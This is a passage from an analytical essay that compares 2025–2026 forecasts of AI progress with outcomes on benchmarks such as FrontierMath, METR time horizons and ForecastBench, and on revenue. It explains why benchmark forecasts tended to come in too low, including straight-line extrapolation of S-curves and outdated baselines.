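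GPT-5.2 earned that score by solving five of the 15 hard problems in the set from the third quarter of 2025, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The four leading models before it had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones, so the advance over earlier AI systems as a group was smaller than the scores suggest. Todd gives a higher result, 53% by the end of 2025, without naming a problem set. That would be eight problems out of 15, so it may be a later result on the same set, but it could equally come from another. The forecast of 14% was far too low on either figure. Later problem sets may be harder, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless of results on them.

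LEAP's forecasts were closer on METR's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

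That already exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts' median, with more than seven months left. Todd had predicted 6 hours, within a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he still considered that on track. The panel also forecast when a model would reach eight hours, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. After Mythos, reaching eight hours required fewer than one and a half more doublings.

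Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look more pessimistic about progress than they were. A record score can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the record passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Anyone who counts the failed forecasts in May or October will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the forecasts were unbiased. Early scoring matters for the time-horizon question, which the panel could still have got roughly right. It can't explain the large misses on FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where the forecasts would have looked low even if progress had stopped.

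### Revenue and everyday use

LEAP's superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may have been too high, although he expected the outcome to fall within his interval.

He reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Most had also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and those cautious forecasts have held up, as forecasts of little change often do.

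### Cotra's ten tasks

It is hard to tell from benchmark scores and revenue which ordinary tasks an AI can finish. So in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025, chose an easier and a harder task in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. She scored all ten forecasts as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

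| Category | Easier task (about 80%) | Status in August | Harder task (about 20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
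| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make a text adventure or visual novel as good as acclaimed ones | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

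AI exceeded Cotra's expectations most in mathematics. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the July olympiad, where a year earlier none had solved the hardest problem. AI agents also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software verified them. Cotra first concluded that AI had beaten her prediction about journal papers. After others replied that the agents could not explain the results well enough to write the papers unaided, she called the outcome ambiguous but thought AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

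Cotra judged that AI was a bit ahead of her forecasts in game play and game design. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps spread over several months. In June, Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which she thought was close to the time a ten-year-old would need. But in *Slay the Spire*, agents with software built for that game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

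Logistics and video were roughly on track. Nobody had shown an AI planning a wedding from start to finish, and Cotra is confident that none had, because it would be profitable and she would have heard about it. She expects poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles in a project of that size. It was unclear whether an AI had organised even a birthday party. Fable guessed that one probably had without anyone documenting it, Sol thought not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view.

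Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This estimate is her judgement about pace across the categories, and the tally alone doesn't establish it. She expected AI to complete four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by December. By August, it had completed two or three of the easier tasks and at most one of the harder ones. Even completing all five easier tasks would not be very surprising. If each had an independent 80% chance, all five would happen about a third of the time. She also acknowledges that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.

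In Planned Obsolescence, she forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. Together, two of those companies had nearly reached that total by July. Her 80th percentile was $300 billion, so she considered a much larger total plausible too.

### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

*AI 2027* is a useful benchmark because few published forecasts predicted faster progress. The AI Futures Project judged that real progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd, citing the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), later put the pace at 70% to 90%. Developments that the scenario fits into twelve months would take about eighteen months at 65% of its pace, and thirteen to seventeen months at 70% to 90%.

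The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The pace estimates therefore average errors in both directions, and they cover only the early part of the scenario. Its boldest claims, about AI taking over AI research, were not yet due.

Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, partly because it was meant to describe the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. A forecaster who thinks delays are more likely than accelerations can expect events to lag such a scenario without having made a mistake. That defence is reasonable, but it also means the lag can't count as evidence that the authors put too much probability on early dates.

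Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic of the other groups over the previous 18 months, and says AI experts were somewhat more accurate but still expected progress to be too slow. He says that mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that whatever they predicted for six months ahead would happen in six to eighteen months.

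Several dated predictions test this claim. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three by company leaders that had come due by September 2026, and it grades all three as failures:

- Elon Musk predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman, of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

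The Ledger is an anonymous website that uses two AI models to check its verdicts. It collects the "loudest" predictions, so it is not a fair sample of what company leaders have said. Its grades also depend on how a claim is interpreted. It counts Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists as a failure because the number of radiologists kept growing, but the forecast it quotes is that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Altman's prediction is similarly hard to grade because people can disagree about when a software agent has joined a workforce.

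Musk's prediction is the most relevant to AGI and the hardest to excuse. In December 2024 he called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence within about a year. Ten months after that deadline, there was still no sign of an AI that could handle a task such as planning a wedding. Todd's description fits narrower predictions better, but it is faint praise even for them, since a result predicted in six months that arrives in eighteen has taken three times as long.

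For longer forecasts, it matters whether the delay is fixed or proportional to the forecast's length. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. If leaders are simply up to a year too early, this would happen by the end of 2028. If events instead take up to three times as long as leaders predict, it could, as an illustration, take until 2034. Todd's evidence covers 18 months and doesn't show which is right.

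### The unsolved mathematics problem

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when AI would solve, in Todd's summary, "an unsolved maths problem, like a Millennium problem", and the median answer was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

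Nobody had formally validated the solution by late October, and Todd notes that validation could take several years. Even if the solution is wrong, the survey's forecast may have failed, depending on how strictly one reads "like a Millennium problem". By October OpenAI had also claimed to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. If any open problem of comparable standing counts, the forecast failed as long as one of those results is correct and important enough. If only the seven Millennium problems count, the outcome depends on whether the Navier–Stokes solution or any similar claim is correct.

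At least one such proof has been reported. In *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is also on the list. He wrote that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Such a check would be much stronger evidence than an ordinary manuscript, provided that the theorem in the code is really the Riemann Hypothesis, which the newsletter's passing mention does not establish.

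Respondents whose median was 2054 could still have given a solution by 2026 some probability. As an illustration, if the chance of a solution were the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply a probability of 1 − 2^(−*t*/30) within *t* years, which is 4% after 21 months. Respondents who expected AI to improve steadily would have put even less probability on the first two years. An outcome in the earliest 4% of a forecast is a serious miss, though a less absurd one than the 28-year gap suggests.

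The phrasing of the question may also have made the forecast date later. But even if it doubled the wait, as the fixed-year version did for HLMI in the 2023 survey, the date without that effect would still be around 2039.

LEAP's experts were less pessimistic. In 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter said 30% or less. Under the same assumption of a constant yearly chance, 60% over fifteen years is about 6% in the first year. Helping to solve a problem is also easier than solving it alone, so the panel's advantage over the survey is smaller than the dates suggest.

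Todd himself had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He explains that he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

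### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasting is itself a cognitive skill. LEAP's members predicted when AI would beat superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing the two. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033.

By July, several AI systems were probably forecasting as accurately as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The same was true of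 entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset" questions from time series such as share prices, and these favour systems that can look up a lot of data. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

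These results show parity with the superforecasters at most, but LEAP's question was about beating them. The human scores are also old, since the superforecasters last answered in 2024. Their questions were different, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

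Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of the panel's superforecasters had raised such problems while predicting an early date. One observed that with enough AI entries, some would eventually beat the human score by chance. After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that some market questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are really dataset questions. It also argued that the leading systems might be copying market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but a test could settle the objection about copying.

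Metaculus compares AI and human forecasters more directly. In each season of its FutureEval tournament, ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
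|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

After a year without clear progress, the bots almost closed the gap with the Pros. In the spring season, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won (Metaculus, 2026). Nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot. By the summer only four did, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published in December. A bot team's score depends heavily on which bots are chosen, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 that summer.

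AI systems also took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the open Metaculus Cup, which ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This was the first time an AI had won. One season's ranking depends a good deal on luck, so the team comparison is better evidence.

Simple extrapolation predicted the ForecastBench result better than the panel did. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, cites a straight-line projection from October 2025 that put parity at November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. That projection was for language models in general, while the July results came from systems with elaborate harnesses. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind these specialized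 systems. Ordinary models would then reach parity around January 2027, two months after the projected date and earlier than any of the panel's three medians.

Extrapolation was less successful on Metaculus's own site. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its general user community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The review covers results up to May and describes the bots as approaching the community's accuracy, so the first date was probably slightly early.

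Most questions in these contests resolve within months, so the results leave the same doubt about forecasting distant events as the superforecasters' records do. Alexander also notes that AI systems have not yet shown the same skill on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted believed the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

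## Why forecasts of test scores fall short

Several mistakes have made forecasts of benchmark scores too low, and arithmetic is enough to correct some of them. The easiest to correct is fitting a straight line to scores that follow a curve.

### Scores rise along an S-curve

Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. One reason is that most problems in a benchmark are usually of medium difficulty, so as models steadily improve, they solve a few easy problems, then many medium ones, and finally the few hard ones.

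Converting scores to log-odds straightens this curve. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They are 0 at 50%, about −2.9 at 5% and about 2.9 at 95%. A gain of 3 units multiplies that ratio by about 20 (e³). The table shows an illustrative benchmark on which the best score gains 3 units every year, next to the forecast from a straight line through the first two scores.

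| Year | Log-odds | Score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.94 | 0.3% | |
| 2 | −2.94 | 5% | |
| 3 | 0.06 | 51% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.06 | 96% | 14% |

In this example, the straight-line forecast for the third year is about 41 points too low, even though progress never speeds up. Anyone watching the raw percentages would see little progress and then what looks like a breakthrough.

Todd made this mistake in his early forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, doubling from 2% is a step of 0.7 units and doubling from 10% is a step of 0.8, so treating all doublings as equal works well at low scores. It doesn't work at higher scores, where a step of 0.8 units takes a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

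A forecaster who knows the shape of the curve can still misjudge how fast scores will climb it. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey about 2025 argued that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was already on the steep part of its curve at 72% and would soon saturate. They forecast scores of around 90%, but the best score reached only 80.9%, a gain of about half a unit in log-odds. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the test's problems were flawed, and the models it had tested had together solved 87% of all the problems. Scores can therefore level off well below 100%, and forecasters who ignore this will predict scores that are too high.

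### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and its hardest problems would take a specialist several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original 50 problems, 48 of them private, and gives results for xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last score is OpenAI's own claim in *GPT-6 Astra*.

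| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2% | −3.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First half of 2026 | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98% (corrected set) | 3.9 |

A straight line through the scores of Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro would have reached about 56% by early September 2026, while one through their log-odds would have reached 98%, the score OpenAI reported. Luck had a lot to do with this match. Grok 4's 2% came from solving a single problem, and errors connecting to xAI's servers affected eight of the 48 problems. If Grok 4 had solved three, the log-odds line would have reached only 79%. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored well below the original log-odds line, and scores caught up only later.

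Log-odds are least reliable just after a benchmark's release, when forecasters most want to use them. When scores are near zero, one more solved problem changes the slope a great deal, and a score of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity.

People who had seen the 38% score still made forecasts that were too low. On 9 May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the median score for the end of the year between 60% and 70% and gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. A straight line in percentages and one in log-odds differ much less in the middle of the curve, so the traders probably misjudged the speed of progress more than its shape.

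Epoch AI also changed the test. In June 2026 it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Across all of FrontierMath, 42% of problems had errors. If it had been impossible to earn credit on any of the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set. That is the extreme case, because an error does not always make a problem unsolvable. Still, part of the rise from 38% to 98% may come from the repairs rather than from better models.

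OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, but GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't support the suspicion that this gave OpenAI's models an advantage. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those OpenAI couldn't, although Epoch AI notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

### Which trend to extend

A forecaster who uses the right curve still has to decide how much past data to fit it to. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) helps because it measures general progress without depending on one test. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Developers rarely run a model on all of them, and old benchmarks saturate as new ones appear. The method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* therefore places models' capabilities and benchmarks'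 difficulties on one scale, using models tested on several benchmarks to link them. In the index's arbitrary units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a new record, and two straight lines fit those records better than one, with the best fit changing slope in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterward, which Epoch AI describes as an acceleration of about 90%. The second rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the first, and the change could have come as early as March 2023. Epoch AI did not test whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit better than the two lines.

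Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, compared several kinds of curve by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Two separate lines described those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

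In early 2025, forecasters had less than a year of data from after the bend. Todd recalls that it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the slower and faster trends. The faster trend then continued. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro held the ECI record with 154 points. Over the next ten months, the slower trend would have raised the record to about 161 and the faster one to about 167. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166.

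#### METR's doubling times

The choice of trend matters even more for METR's time horizon, because the horizon grows exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The report gave three doubling times, each based on data starting in a different year. The forecasts in the last column are simple extrapolations from 320 minutes.

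| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Nineteen hours is about half a working week, and 93 hours is more than two working weeks. Splitting the difference between the two trends on a logarithmic scale gives a forecast of 42 hours, which would be too low by a factor of 2.2 if the faster trend continued and too high by the same factor if the slower one returned. This compromise limits the error, but it matches neither trend. A wide interval, or separate probabilities for the two trends, would show the uncertainty better.

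Expecting a slowdown was reasonable. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the rapid growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of that budget.

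METR could not easily tell which trend was right, because a model's horizon is hard to estimate without many tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by only slightly more than that after a full year.

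Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. A correction METR made in early 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as about 4.9 hours in METR's October 2026 data, instead of 5.3. Starting from 4.9 hours, the slowest and fastest forecasts would be 18 and 85 hours.

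METR has since extended its measurements with new evaluations of public models, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives four months as the doubling time on the earlier chart. At that rate, 320 minutes would become about 43 hours in a year, which is between the slowest and fastest forecasts.

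New tasks only partly settle the question, because they change what the horizon measures. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, an untested problem that could affect the doubling time too.

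Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises with length as METR assumes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

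This is a reason to distrust the fastest trend, because leading models crossed most of the easy stretch soon after that trend began. The horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. But growth stayed fast beyond that stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 113 days. Two models with such wide intervals aren't enough to establish a trend, but the growth between them is closer to the fast trend than to the one that begins in 2019.

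#### A second acceleration

Forecasters who have adopted the faster trend may now face the same choice. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

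The public ECI scores show no such change; the record has risen at about the same speed as before. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and no lasting change in speed, but the unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

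According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

### Starting points that are out of date

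A forecast that uses the right growth rate will still be poor if it starts from an outdated score. A week after Cotra registered her forecasts, the o3 announcement raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The benchmark was less than two months old at the time.

In log-odds, o3's gain was 2.7 units. Models rose from 2% to 40.7% by the end of 2025, a total gain of 3.5 units, so almost four-fifths of the gain came before 2025 began. Using Epoch AI's lower score for o3, 18.7%, the share is still more than two-thirds. Forecasters who answered before o3 was announced had to predict that jump as well as the progress made in 2025.

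Those who answered afterwards had a newer score to start from, but it was too high a baseline for the test that would decide the question. OpenAI had used a different set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI later used 290, and OpenAI may also have used a better harness or more computing power. Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey admits to a similar mistake. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, partly because he had been too impressed by o3.

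Public scores are always somewhat out of date, because companies test models for months before releasing them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. A forecaster who starts from the best released model is partly predicting results that a company already has. Outsiders can't correct for this delay exactly, but a forecast for the next few months should allow for it.

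### Judging a test by how hard it looks

Some forecasters did not extend a trend. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote for their forecasts on Cybench, the set of cybersecurity tasks where the survey's median was 20 points too low. Many respondents described how hard the tasks seemed without explaining how that led to a number. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous.

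Respondents who gave low forecasts for OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, often argued that it required a model to understand what was on the screen, which language models did poorly at the time. But a model can do much of the test with text commands instead. These respondents had judged the tasks' difficulty by how a person would do them.

Fithian's result shows why human intuition is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. People would consider a 30-minute task much harder than a two-minute one, but over that range the difference barely affects AI performance. Other tasks are harder for AI than people would expect. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

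Judging by difficulty can make a forecast too high as well. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath in 2025, because about a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level and half were graduate level. He assumed models would solve most of these before they started solving the research problems. But the levels did not separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem by an informal argument.

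A few forecasters did not look closely enough at the test and predicted impossibly high scores. The highest possible average score on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems, was about 1.82 by the survey's figures.

### Whether selection produces the surprises

The record of low forecasts might reflect which tests people choose more than it reflects AI. Scores on new benchmarks start near zero because designers leave out whatever models can already do. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a clear example in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%.

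The way designers choose test problems may make forecasts too low. When they keep the problems that current models fail, some of those failures will have shallow causes, such as a missing tool or too small a budget, which developers can fix quickly. Scores would then rise faster at first than models improve in general, and a forecaster who knew only the general trend would predict scores that are too low. No one has directly measured the size of this effect. A low starting score also leaves plenty of room for improvement, but this does not by itself make forecasts too low, because forecasters know the score.

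Benchmarks need checkable answers, and developers can use the same kind of check to train models by reinforcement learning. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, in which the length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a strong objection to treating benchmark scores as a measure of practical ability, but it does not explain why forecasts of the scores themselves were too low, because the forecasters were asked about those same clear-cut tasks.

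Selective attention could also make underestimates look more common than they are. News outlets cover a benchmark that is beaten three years early, but not SWE-bench Verified ending seven points below its forecast. The best safeguard is to count every question in a set fixed in advance. The 69 Metaculus questions showed no overall bias, although the forecasts for benchmarks were still too low. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters clearly underestimated two of the five benchmarks, overestimated one and came close on the other two. Selective attention has therefore probably exaggerated a real tendency to underestimate benchmark scores.

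Flaws in a test can raise or lower scores. The errors in FrontierMath probably lowered scores until Epoch AI fixed them, which made the later rise look steeper. METR's correction lowered the time horizons of recent models, whereas ErnestScribbler found that including people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

Revenue is the best evidence that selection doesn't fully explain why forecasts were too low. Nobody designed revenue to start near zero or chose it because AI could easily be trained on it, yet both AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's superforecasters underestimated it. Epoch AI points out that AI Digest's respondents were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else, and they still predicted only half the actual revenue.

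Forecasts of revenue have also been too low, which shows that low forecasts are not confined to artificial tests. But revenue can grow because more people buy the same product, so underestimating it is not the same as underestimating what AI can do. The misses on revenue also don't show that people underestimate the effects of AI in general, since the cautious forecasts for employment and GDP have held up.

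Other signs of real use could not have been built into a benchmark. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% by August, according to Epoch AI. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may have become more willing to admit using AI, so the true rise could be smaller.

### How predictable the scores are

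A combined index has been easier to predict than the scores on individual tests. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the ECI record would be 169 at the end of the year, close to what the faster trend implied. The record had reached 166 by September, so that forecast looks good. She also wrote in Planned Obsolescence that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the main FrontierMath problems, but guessed that the real score would be nearer 80% because progress slows close to saturation. By September the best score was 94%, even though the ECI record was still below 169.

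Part of this gap may come from the corrections to FrontierMath, which affected the main problems as well as Tier 4. Part of it comes from uneven progress across subjects. On Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. At 15.5 points a year, Astra's four-point lead in mathematics over its general score equals about three months of progress. Averaging across tests smooths out such differences, but a forecast of the score on one test has to account for them.

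Careful extrapolation can fail even with years of data. A group of researchers measured how long a task a model can complete without writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, their median prediction was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra had nearly saturated the researchers' tasks, but even its low end exceeds the prediction for 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a horizon of 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

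## From progress in many domains to parity in all of them

AI will match people in every cognitive domain only when it matches them in the slowest one, so it can beat forecasts on many tests without coming much closer to full parity. Faster-than-expected progress in mathematics should change the expected date only if it is also evidence about the slowest domain. Forecasters need to know which domains lag and whether progress elsewhere speeds them up.

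### Ten domains and their average

Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains from the rest, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

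Each domain is worth ten points. The framework specifies tasks but no fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available. The table shows the scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.
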